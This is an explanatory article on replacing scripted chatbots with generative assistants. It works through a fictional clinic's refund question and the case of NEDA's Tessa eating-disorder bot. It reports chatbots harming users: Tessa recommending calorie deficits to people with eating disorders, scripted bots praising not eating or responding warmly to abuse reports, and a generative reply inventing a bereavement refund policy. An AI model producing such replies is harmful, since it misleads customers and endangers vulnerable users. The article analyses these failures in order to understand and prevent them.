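# Replacing Scripted Chatbots with Generative Assistants: What Organizations Can No Longer Guarantee

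## How scripted bots and generative assistants produce an answer

A chatbot is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in everyday language, usually on a website or in an app. Businesses, charities and public bodies use chatbots to answer routine questions about opening hours, orders, bookings and refunds. For most of their history, chatbots worked from scripts. A scripted bot selects every reply from a fixed list written in advance, called the closed reply set. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many organizations have turned to generative assistants, in which a language model composes each reply word by word. A language model is software that uses patterns in very large amounts of text to compute which words are likely to come next.

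Up to three parties are involved in providing such a program. The deployer is the organization that offers the chatbot to its customers or users. The vendor is the company that builds, configures or hosts it. The model provider, commonly OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, supplies the language model that the vendor's product runs on.

A fictional clinic has 12 staff, none of them technical, and handles 1,500 chatbot conversations a month through an assistant it bought from a vendor. Patients pay a $50 deposit when they book. The clinic's written policy allows a refund with 48 hours' notice and mentions no exceptions. When someone has a good reason for cancelling late, the practice manager decides. One evening, a patient who cancelled the day before an appointment wants to ask, "I had to cancel because of a death in the family, can I get my money back?" The clinic's assistant is generative, but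 the clinic could have used any of four designs, three of them scripted.

### Menus, classifiers and templates

*Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a standard definition of a rule-based chatbot as one in which a decision tree or a database of keywords triggers preset replies. The simplest design is a menu of buttons with no text box, so the patient cannot send the message about the death in the family. The patient presses "Appointments", then "Cancellations and refunds", and the program displays the text stored at that branch, whatever the reason for cancelling: "We refund deposits if you cancel at least 48 hours before your appointment. For other questions, please call reception."

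Some rule-based bots also accept typed text and search it for keywords. The message contains "cancel" but not "refund", so such a bot may send instructions for cancelling an appointment to someone who has already cancelled one.

An intent classifier handles free text better. This software assigns each message to one of a fixed list of purposes, or intents, each with its own prepared reply. The vendor draws up the list ("book appointment", "cancel appointment", "refund" and so on) and collects example messages for every intent. The software derives statistical associations from these examples, so "money back" can count towards "refund" without anyone having written a rule for it. It then scores the patient's message against every intent, say 0.70 for "refund", 0.25 for "cancel appointment" and very little for the rest. If the highest score, here for "refund", exceeds a threshold, the program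 sends the reply stored under that intent, which is probably the same text about 48 hours that the menu displays. If no score exceeds the threshold, the program sends a stock apology or starts a handover, passing the conversation to a person.

Classifiers can be very accurate when a message matches an intent on their list. In *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues (2025) adapted a classifier to two public collections of service dialogues, and it found the right intent for 99% of messages in one and 98% in the other. But the second collection is synthetic. Its 26,872 question-and-answer pairs cover 27 intents, so every message in it has a correct label, which may not be true of a real patient's message. Unless someone at the clinic thought of bereavement as an intent, the classifier files the message under refunds and ignores the rest of the sentence. Messages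 with two requests cause similar trouble. Bolshinsky and colleagues point out that if a customer wants to update an address and also check a payment, a rigid classifier might pick only one of the two.

A template adds facts about the particular customer. After the classifier has chosen "refund", the program needs certain details, which developers call slots. Here it asks for the booking reference, looks up the booking in the clinic's appointment system and finds a cancellation 20 hours before the appointment. A rule compares 20 with 48 and selects the template for late cancellations. The program then fills the blanks: "You cancelled your appointment on 14 May with 20 hours' notice. We refund deposits only with 48 hours' notice, so we cannot return your $50." The reply is correct and specific, but harsh for someone who has just lost a relative. Its wording still comes from the closed reply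 set, and only the date, the hours and the amount vary from patient to patient.

### Why organizations switch

The clinic could write a kinder template for bereaved patients, but someone would have to foresee the need, write the reply, get it approved, and supply enough example messages for the classifier to separate "death in the family" from ordinary refund requests. Every new topic, from flu vaccinations to a change of parking rules, requires the same work. Bolshinsky and colleagues name this labour and cascading errors as main drawbacks of the intent-based approach. Once the classifier has chosen the wrong intent, the later steps cannot detect the mistake and will probably produce a wrong reply.

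Customers run into the same limits. The CFPB likens a bot with a narrow vocabulary to a command line, where people must know the correct phrase to get what they want. It also quotes complaints about "doom loops", in which a bank's chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. These complaints come from people who had trouble, so they do not show how common the trouble is.

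A language model removes most of the advance work. Nobody has to list the intents, and the model can usually give a relevant reply to wording that nobody foresaw. To test whether anything is lost without the classification step, Bolshinsky and colleagues adapted a small language model to customer service and scored how close its replies came in meaning to reference answers. The model scored 0.86 without an intent label and 0.87 with one. They conclude in favour of the label, though on these numbers the advantage is slight. Closeness to a reference answer is also a loose test for a question about money, since a reply can match the right one in nearly every word and still get the refund rule wrong.

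Official statistics show that chatbot use is growing, although they rarely separate scripted chatbots from generative ones. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses reported using AI over the previous 12 months, up from 12.2% a year earlier. Among those AI users, 28.2% had virtual agents or chatbots, up from 24.8%. That is about 5% of all businesses, up from about 3%.

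In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) counted only generative assistants. They searched a public archive of web pages for traces of 17 chatbot products of the kind that small organizations add to their sites, and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. These totals overstate the number of working assistants, since 125 of the 200 sites the researchers checked from the August 2024 list had a chatbot that worked.

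### The generative assistant

A generative assistant builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than picking a finished reply from a list. The language model receives a block of text and computes how probable each possible token is as the next one. The program selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the selection. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token, while at higher values it sometimes takes less probable ones. The products that Kaya and colleagues examined usually used a temperature of 0 or 0.2, which keeps the effect of chance small.

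Much therefore depends on what the block of text contains. It opens with the system prompt, the instructions that the vendor or deployer writes and the model receives with every conversation. The clinic's might be: "You are the assistant of a medical clinic. Be polite. Answer only from the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, refer the patient to reception." The rest of the block contains passages from the clinic's documents, the conversation so far and the patient's new message.

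A general-purpose model has no information about this clinic's deposits. Retrieval grounding supplies it by giving the model passages from the deployer's own documents and telling it to answer from them. *Talk2X* (Krupp, Hevesi et al., 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that does this for ordinary websites. Ahead of time, a crawler extracts the text from the site's web pages and PDF files and cuts it into chunks. Another program converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and stores the vector with a link to the original page.

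When a message arrives, the basic method converts it into a vector as well and retrieves the chunks with the nearest vectors. "Can I get my money back" should be close to a paragraph on deposit refunds even though the two share hardly any words. Talk2X also lets the model request several searches with different terms if the first results aren't enough. Some products skip the search and copy a whole document into the block of text, which is practical for a clinic with a handful of pages.

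The method can work well. Krupp and colleagues asked 108 people to find information on a research portal, some with the assistant and some by browsing the portal themselves. Those with the assistant finished faster and answered more accurately. However, the study did not compare the assistant with a scripted bot.

For the bereaved patient, the search returns the clinic's paragraph on deposits and perhaps a page that mentions compassion for patients in difficult times. The model might then compose a reply that no person wrote and that is better than any of the earlier ones: "I'm very sorry for your loss. We normally refund deposits with 48 hours' notice. Please call reception, who can ask whether an exception is possible."

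The model might also write, "I'm very sorry for your loss. In the case of a bereavement we refund your deposit in full. Please send us a copy of the death certificate within 30 days." Nothing in the clinic's documents supports the offer or the deadline. This is an invented answer, commonly called a hallucination: a fluent reply that states as fact something that is not in the deployer's documents. Many businesses have bereavement rules like this, so the words plausibly follow the apology, but here they are false. Word-by-word generation includes no separate step that compares the finished reply with the policy. A vendor can add such a step as a guardrail, which is any control outside the model's own judgment that blocks, replaces or limits the model's output or actions.

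### Who can change what

In the scripted designs, the refund reply changes when someone rewrites it or edits the rule or classifier that selects it. The generative assistant's reply depends on several components controlled by different parties.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Possible effect on the refund question |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's web pages and documents | Clinic | A new sentence about bereavement reaches the model after the next crawl |
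| System prompt | Clinic or vendor | A new instruction sends all refund questions to reception |
| Temperature and choice of model | Vendor, often also the clinic | Wording and accuracy shift for every topic |
| Search method | Vendor | The paragraph on deposits no longer reaches the model |
| The model itself | Model provider | The same message and passages lead to a different reply |

Kaya and colleagues distinguish two arrangements a website owner can buy, which divide the work differently. In one, the owner installs a plugin, opens an account with the model provider and pays for usage directly. In the other, a vendor's servers connect the website to the model provider, and the owner pays the vendor a regular fee and adjusts the assistant through a dashboard. A clinic without technical staff has good reason to prefer the second arrangement. In the check of 200 websites, 30 of the 69 visible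 chatbots on self-managed accounts did not work, most often because the owner's paid quota had run out. Of the 93 that ran through a vendor, 7 did not work.

A dashboard gives the clinic a good deal of control over its assistant, but few owners seem to use much of it. Kaya and colleagues obtained the system prompts of 219 live chatbots, all running on the most widely used of the 17 products, and found that 76% were minor variations on default templates from the vendor or other sources. 97% of the prompts included an instruction to decline questions outside the assistant's scope. The clinic's assistant therefore probably follows instructions that a stranger wrote for thousands of customers, without considering deposits.

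The clinic can also change its assistant without meaning to. Many of these products regularly re-crawl the deployer's website, so a receptionist who tidies up the cancellation page also changes the assistant's source material.

The clinic has the least influence over the model. Providers release new models and retire old ones, and a vendor may move all its customers to a new one on a single day. Some contracts offer version pinning, which keeps the model and settings fixed until the deployer agrees to a change. Without pinning, the answer to the bereaved patient can change overnight without anyone at the clinic changing anything. Pinning works only while the old model remains available. Two of the broken chatbots in the 200-site check had stopped working because the model behind them had been retired.

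## What a scripted bot guarantees and what it does not

Each of the clinic's three scripted designs would let the practice manager know, before any patient used the chatbot, every sentence that it could send. This makes a scripted bot feel safe, but the feeling rests on several properties, and a bot can have some of them without the others:

1. Closure: every reply comes from a finite list that exists before the conversation begins.
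2. Prior approval: someone with authority to speak for the deployer read and accepted each reply before the bot could send it.
3. Repeatability: the same input always produces the same reply, where the input includes earlier messages and any records that the bot looks up.
4. Local edits: rewriting one reply makes no difference to customers who would have received another.
5. No unlisted promises: the bot cannot make a promise that no reply on the list contains.
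6. Traceability: for any reply, the deployer can find out who wrote it.

*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams et al., 2026) calls such systems "answer-closed". Woebot, a mental health chatbot, is a well-documented example. Its maker, Woebot Health, states that its writers wrote everything Woebot says, its clinicians reviewed the text, and the program does not generate completely new sentences.

Closure depends on the software, while approval and traceability also depend on the organization that deploys it. If the clinic goes live with the vendor's stock replies and nobody there reads them, the bot has a closed set of replies that no one at the clinic has approved. A vendor can also make the set open-ended by adding generated replies, as happened with Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot.

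### What reading the list proves

We can model the bot as a function f that takes an input x and returns a reply f(x). The closed set of k replies is R = {r1, ..., rk}. Closure means that f(x) is in R for every input x.

Suppose the practice manager wants to rule out any offer of a refund with less than 48 hours' notice. The manager reads r1 to rk and finds no such offer. Every reply is one of these texts, so no message from a patient can produce the offer. This holds however f works, even if the classifier is poor or the patient tries to trick the bot. Reading k texts is therefore enough to prove a claim about an unlimited number of possible inputs.

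For a small organization, k is small. If the clinic's bot has 120 replies averaging 60 words, one person can read all 7,200 words in an hour, at an unhurried 120 words a minute. Templates take slightly more work, because the manager reads the late-cancellation template once, with its blanks, and then needs a separate check on what can fill them, for example that the amount never exceeds the deposit.

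If a generative assistant's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a reply has 100,000 possibilities, so there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible 50-token replies. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^100 makes sense, 10^150 remain. Someone who had read one reply a second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than 10^18.

The likelihood of a bad reply depends on the total probability the model gives to all bad replies, which this number does not measure. Suppose a vast number of possible answers to the refund question are wrong, but their probabilities add up to 0.0001. The assistant would then answer that question wrongly about once in 10,000 replies. Even if each of the clinic's 1,500 monthly conversations included one reply to that question, that would be about one wrong answer every seven months. Clinics already accept a similar range of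 possible replies from receptionists, who could also say an astronomical number of sentences. Conversely, if the only refund reply in a closed set of 120 is wrong, it misinforms every patient who receives it.

The number does show that nobody can read R in advance, so the manager has to rely on samples, which can support an estimate of how often bad replies occur but cannot prove that there are none. People can still read the replies afterwards on a small scale. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) reports a trial of a partly generative version of Woebot. After the trial, the study team read all 2,207 generated replies, which users had already seen. They found no breach of their rules, which banned medical advice and diagnoses among other things, but they considered four replies undesirable. One told a user who felt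 hungover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

### Repeating, editing and tracing a reply

Repeatability matters most after a complaint. If a patient objects to a scripted bot's reply, the clinic can enter the same message with the same records and see what the patient saw, as long as the classifier has not changed since. Some scripted bots choose at random between approved wordings, so the clinic may not get the same reply again, but the bot can still send only approved text.

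A generative assistant may not be repeatable even at a temperature of 0, which should make it so. Aydin and colleagues cite research in which language models gave varying output under settings that should have prevented it. Even a perfectly repeatable assistant would lack closure, because a message with one word changed is a different input and may produce a reply that nobody has seen before.

Because edits to a scripted bot are local, they need little checking. When the clinic rewrites its refund reply, the manager can reread that reply and ignore the other 119. In a generative assistant, the system prompt is part of the input to every reply, so an instruction to be gentler with bereaved patients might also alter an answer about parking. But if the clinic raises its deposit to $60 and four scripted replies mention $50, someone has to find and correct all four. If a generative assistant takes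 the deposit from a single policy page, only that page needs correcting, provided that the search retrieves the new text.

The property covers the wording of replies, but not which reply a message gets. If the vendor retrains the classifier to recognize a new "bereavement" intent, some messages it used to classify as "refund" may be assigned to other intents. The manager can read the one new reply in a minute, but an unknown number of messages now get a different reply than before.

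Because the reply set is closed, a scripted bot cannot make a promise that is not on the list, except when a reply takes its meaning from the question. The manager sees no promise in "Yes, we can help with that" when reading it in a list, but it sounds very much like one to a patient who has just asked, "So I'll get my $50 back?" A careful reviewer would therefore remove bare agreement from the reply set, or at least make each reply restate what it agrees to.

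The records needed for traceability are easy to keep in a scripted bot. Aydin and colleagues built an assistant for a civil rights archive and stored each expert answer with its question and sources. For a generated reply, a good log can include the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the model's name. These help explain where an error came from, but the reply has no human author who can explain what it was meant to say.

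### Approved text as the wrong answer

None of the six properties guarantees that a reply is true. The person who approves a sentence may be mistaken, or the policy it describes may change afterward. A deployer may be liable for a false reply, as Air Canada was in Moffatt v. Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

These properties also do not ensure that a reply is right for the question. "Reception opens at 8 tomorrow" is a good reply to a question about parking permits but a dangerous one to a report of chest pain. Someone who reads all of R can verify any claim about the texts themselves, such as "no reply offers a late refund". But whether a reply is right depends on both the input x and the reply f(x), and the number of possible inputs is unlimited, so nobody can check every pair.

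The bot therefore depends on its classifier. A classifier that is 92% accurate misroutes 800 of every 10,000 messages, and each misrouted message gets an approved answer to a question the customer did not ask. At the clinic, which has 1,500 conversations a month with one classified message in each, this comes to 120 patients a month. If a conversation contains three messages and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is misrouted is 1 − 0.92^3, or about 22%.

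This happened to Singapore's Ministry of Health in October 2021. Malay Mail (2021) reported that someone told the ministry's "Ask Jamie" chatbot that their daughter had tested positive for Covid and asked what to do. The bot recommended condoms or abstinence for the duration of a partner's pregnancy, which was probably sensible advice for a different illness. The ministry called the replies "misaligned" and temporarily disabled the bot.

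In another test, in December 2018, the BBC's Geoff White sent messages reporting child sexual abuse to two wellbeing chatbots, Woebot and Wysa. *2.3.1 Safety*, a chapter on digital mental health services, reports that neither bot told the apparent victim to seek emergency help. When the tester posed as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex, Woebot replied that "it also shows me how much you care about connection" and called this beautiful. When the tester added that they were scared, it suggested, "Rewrite your negative thought so that it's more balanced." The Children's Commissioner for England concluded that the bots were not fit for use by children. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18.

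These sentences might be harmless, even kind, to an adult worried about a friendship, and a clinician reading them in a list could reasonably have approved them. Touchkin, the company behind Wysa, defended its app by saying that it would not raise the risk of self-harm even when it misclassified a message. This closed-set argument can work for direct encouragement of self-harm, which a reviewer can recognize in the text and remove, but it is much weaker for a failure to help. A reply that leaves out an emergency number does harm only when the person needed one, so the reviewer cannot find the fault in the text alone.

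### Messages that match nothing on the list

The bots' writers may not have prepared for either the abuse reports or the Covid question. In that case, a good classifier should choose no intent, so that the bot can apologize or start a handover. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, treat choosing an intent anyway as the more serious kind of error, because the user receives a completely wrong response. An unnecessary apology only prompts the user to try again.

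Larson and colleagues published a collection of messages covering 150 intents, plus messages that fit none of them. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) uses this collection to compare a classifier trained on labelled examples with a language model given only the list of intents. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tests language models on real customer calls alongside "decision models", which choose from a list of options and report a probability for each.

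| Classifier | Source | Right intent, when one fits | Recognized that none fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow | Larson and colleagues | 91.7% | 28.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on examples | Rodrigues and Vas | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, language model | Rodrigues and Vas | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| OpenJev, decision model | Laskar and colleagues | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, language model | Laskar and colleagues | 86.4% | 84.7% |

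Dialogflow's 28.5% came after training with extra examples of messages that fit nothing. With fewer examples it recognized only 14%.

The OpenJev row shows how a vendor could quote a correct figure and still mislead a clinic. In the calls that Laskar and colleagues used, 618 customer messages matched an intent and 144 did not. OpenJev correctly classified 92% of the 618, but it also assigned an intent to about 105 of the 144, which brought its accuracy over all 762 messages down to 80%. A scripted bot would have answered each of those roughly 105 messages with an approved reply on a subject the customer had not raised.

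Raising the confidence threshold helps, but it helps least with messages that nobody foresaw. Another decision model, JEV, was right 97% of the time when it gave a probability of at least 0.9, but in 12 of its 14 errors at that level, it assigned an intent to a message that had none.

A vendor's test may also use tidier messages than real customers send. *HINT3* (2020) found a significant gap between performance on queries that three live chatbots received over 15 days and performance on messages that paid volunteers had written for test collections. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* studied Belgian adults using a bot that seems to have matched messages against stored questions, as an intent classifier does. Researchers judged by hand whether each answer was relevant to the question, and on average 53% were. Only 4% of answers were some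 form of "I don't understand", so more than four in ten must have been irrelevant without telling the user that the bot had not understood.

### Customers who give up

Even when a scripted bot replies that it can't help, the customer still has no answer. The best measurements of what happens next come from Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*. They examined 17,136 exchanges between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot, recorded over three months in 2017, and marked each one where the bot failed to move the conversation forward. The bot failed on 25% of typed messages and 0.4% of button presses.

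This partly supports using menus, but people can only press the buttons they see. Someone whose question has no button will type it or leave, and neither outcome is counted as a failure of the buttons.

In 88% of the failures, the message was about something the bot was meant to handle, and the bot failed only because of the wording. In roughly half of all failures the bot said it did not understand the message, and in the rest it mistook the message for something else. After 17.6% of failures, the user left and did not return for at least ten days, and 45% of these departures followed a single failure. Some of these users presumably got their answer from the bank's website or a branch, so not every departure is a lost customer.

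Users of the bank's bot sometimes added an explanation to an earlier message, as the bereaved patient might by writing "it was because my mother died" after receiving the standard refund text. When the bot failed to recognize such an addition, more than half of the users abandoned it.

The CFPB warns that a scripted chatbot may fail to recognize a dispute unless the customer uses specific words, so the process for resolving it never starts. It adds that the chatbot's limited vocabulary is a particular problem for people with limited English. One credit card customer complained that a virtual assistant kept "sending me in circles" on the day a payment was due, and expected a late fee as a result. A clinic with older patients, or patients who speak different languages, should expect similar trouble.

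In the Woebot trial, the most direct comparison of a scripted bot with a generative one, 160 people used one version or the other for two weeks. Both versions described the user's problem back to them and asked whether the description was right. Users said it was 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% of the time with the scripted one. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied and reported an equally strong bond with the bot. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it suggests that people tolerate a good deal of misunderstanding, at least when the script still helps them.

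More replies would reduce the dead ends, but each one takes work to write and approve. For questions that call for judgment, Aydin and colleagues had three graduate students answer independently, a scholar combine their answers and another expert grade the result. The expert still gave one short answer 3 for accuracy and 1 for comprehensiveness. On factual questions, their rule-based assistant matched the reference answers better than the language models did. However, they had trained it on questions from the same set, and it could not answer questions that nobody had prepared.

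A deployer can improve the classifier without giving up closure. Woebot Health says it uses language models mainly to sort messages into a given set of categories, and that users then see only text that a person wrote. The language models in the table recognized about 85% of the messages that matched no intent, which suggests what this approach could achieve. At the clinic, such a bot would be less likely to treat the message about a death in the family as a routine refund request. It could then send a reply about bereavement, if someone had written one, or pass the patient to reception.

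## When the vendor changes the system: the Tessa eating disorder chatbot

A scripted chatbot's guarantees last only while it stays scripted, and the organization using it does not always control whether it does. In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, began offering a scripted chatbot called Tessa on its website. Later that year the vendor, Cass, added a feature that generated new replies. NEDA says nobody told it about the change. In May 2023 Tessa gave dieting advice to people who had mentioned their eating disorders, and NEDA took it offline.

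### The scripted Tessa and its trial

University researchers, including the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, built Tessa with funding from NEDA. They adapted an older online program that worked better when human moderators encouraged its users, and hoped that a chatbot could provide some of this encouragement at low cost. The new program, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and healthy eating. It was intended for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. It ran on the platform of X2AI, a company that later became Cass.

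In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, by a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall symptoms of eating disorders also fell more at three months, but not at six. Changes in depression, anxiety and acceptance of thinness as an ideal did not differ between the groups. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.4 times as high with the chatbot at three months and 2.1 times as high at six. A comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether another program would have done as well.

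*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa's scripts performed with 2,409 users, who sent 52,129 messages over nine months. The researchers had written warm replies to keep people going, but Tessa sometimes sent them after answers that nobody had expected. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa's reply included "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". Another user said she had felt best about her body "when I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa replied that it was awesome that she could recognize such a moment.

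Seven team members divided up the transcripts each month, and the team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months. The process seems to have helped, since the reviewers found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines that users wrote after March 10, 2020. But edits that go beyond the wording of replies can affect other parts of a scripted bot. After the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID, the opt-out function failed, and people who typed "STOP" kept receiving messages.

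Even this version of Tessa was not entirely the researchers' own. X2AI's platform supplied a crisis module, a program that rated messages as positive or negative, and a function that recognized and answered questions. One user triggered the crisis module by writing that negative talk about her body was "only hurting myself", which started a loop that lasted until she gave up. Chan and colleagues call Tessa a "hybrid model" because of these components. The AI parts they describe seem only to have selected from a fixed set of prepared replies, but the vendor controlled the part that handled users' questions.

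### The upgrade and the dieting advice

Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, described the 2022 change as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The feature used generative AI and addressed a weakness of the scripted Tessa, which had responded to many questions by saying it had no answer.

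In May 2023, news spread that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that people and the bot exchanged 25,000 messages over the Memorial Day weekend, a 600% increase. One visitor, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked whether she could lose weight safely without engaging the disorder. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, Tessa said yes and recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day to lose one to two pounds a week.

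The bot also suggested that Maxwell track her measurements with skinfold calipers. When she answered that she had used those during her eating disorder, the bot suggested where to buy some, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023). The psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and received similar advice.

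According to Maxwell, NEDA officials first called her claims a lie in a social media post, then deleted it after she sent them screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

Most of this advice is conventional, and doctors consider it generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws said that Cass had restricted the feature's data to authoritative sources and that generated answers carried disclaimers. Both precautions may have worked as designed. They reduce the risk of false statements, but here ordinary dieting advice reached people it could make ill. The researchers who wrote the script knew who would read it and left such advice out.

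Cass reviewed the weekend's 25,000 messages and found that about 25, or 0.1%, were unhealthy. That percentage is hard to interpret because the total seems to include everything users typed and the old script sent. Only the generated answers could go wrong in this way, mainly those about food and weight. If there were 250 such answers, one in ten was unhealthy. NEDA also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to the charity, which seems inconsistent with a complaint it forwarded to Cass in October 2022.

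### What remains in dispute

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, wrote that the charity was "never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Rauws says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both may be right, because a contract can permit upgrades in general terms without requiring the vendor to announce each one.

Thompson's other statements suggest that she did not know. After the shutdown, she still called Tessa "a closed system" in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023). Rauws was not fully forthcoming at first. When The Wall Street Journal asked whether Cass had added an AI component, he said that some of its chatbots had generative AI, but not whether Tessa did.

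Rauws also says NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer earlier in 2023. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means. Even if NEDA did report one, people cannot tell from a single odd reply whether a person or a model wrote it.

The October 2022 complaint concerned a reply that recommended fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent in the screenshots, and the text was soon gone. Rauws says that this reply was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Again, both could be right, since the platform held scripts by other people. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* (Dosovitsky, Pineda and colleagues, 2020) describes Tess, X2AI's general mental health bot, which had a "Depression diet" module of 27 standard messages that included eating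 tips, but nothing shows that the snack reply came from that module.

The scripted Tessa congratulated a user who planned not to eat, and if Rauws is right, a script also produced the snack advice. The case is therefore not a simple contrast between safe scripts and dangerous generative AI. The advantage of the script was that the team could find a bad line, rewrite it and be sure that no later user would see it.

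Tessa had been through a trial and had been on NEDA's website for 15 months, so it is also too simple to blame the charity for replacing its staff with an untested chatbot. The generative feature had been running for about five of those months or longer, and was exposed only after a burst of hostile publicity brought in enough testers. NEDA had told helpline volunteers that it would "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, though it later denied that Tessa was a replacement.

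Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based. They cite its reply "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who had just listed reasons for hating herself. The example does not support this claim, because Chan and colleagues describe the reply as a standard scripted line, sent whatever the user wrote. Sharp and colleagues argue more convincingly that nobody can assume results from a rule-based chatbot carry over to an AI chatbot, or that an AI chatbot's results still hold after an upgrade. This applies to Tessa because NEDA was running a changed version of the software tested in the trial of 700 women.

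NEDA said Tessa would return only with its original rule-based design. Sharp's own team chose a rule-based design for its eating disorder chatbot because of such concerns, according to InsideOut Institute's *‘It gave me hope’*.

### How an assistant changes while the deployer does nothing

Adding a feature is a large change, but Tessa's designers still had to guess what had happened. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft suspected a bug or "a feature turned on", she says in WMAR 2 News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023). Other changes are smaller and harder to notice.

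The vendor may edit the system prompt. Suppose the clinic's vendor adds "Be reassuring when a customer is upset" to the template that all its clients share. The assistant might then answer the bereaved patient's question about the deposit more generously than the policy allows. In 2025, three faulty system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The companies behind Grok blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

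A model provider can also replace a model with a new version without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists this among the reasons identical requests get different replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) says that providers make such changes for safety updates, lower costs and new infrastructure, often without notice. One way to cut costs is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. In an early case, in March 2023, developers reported that GPT-4 followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that deployers take between a day and several weeks to detect such a change, because the software keeps running without error messages.

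Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to detect these changes from outside. They send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in return, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's computed probabilities) of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the test averages several responses from an earlier period and several from a later one. For n tokens with earlier averages a_i and later averages b_i, it computes

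S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

The researchers test whether S is larger than chance would produce by pooling all the responses, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often the groups differ by at least S. If this rarely happens, they conclude that the system's responses have changed.

They applied the test to more than four months of hourly data from 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. At the six providers with the highest rates, it flagged 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of endpoint data, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 a year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The test also reacts to new hardware or serving software and does not show whether replies became better or worse, so many of these changes may have made no difference to customers.

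*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found large differences in stability between providers serving what was nominally the same model. A vendor can therefore change the clinic's assistant by moving the same model to a cheaper host.

Sometimes the provider retires the model the assistant uses, and the vendor must choose a replacement or let the assistant stop working. The provider would normally announce the retirement date to its direct customers. Here that customer is the vendor, so the clinic finds out in time only if the vendor tells it.

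If the replacement comes from another provider, the requests may need translating into a different format. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, ran artificial requests through widely used translation software. In 127 of 685 translations, the software silently changed information about the prompt, speaker roles or tools that it could have preserved. In a separate experiment, one translator deleted a system instruction that disabled a tool. The translated request was still valid, and nothing warned the sender. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the tool in all 11 trials with the instruction in place, and in none without it. The instruction came in the middle of a conversation, so the result does not show how often translation would damage a clinic's opening system prompt.

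### Why identical requests can get different replies

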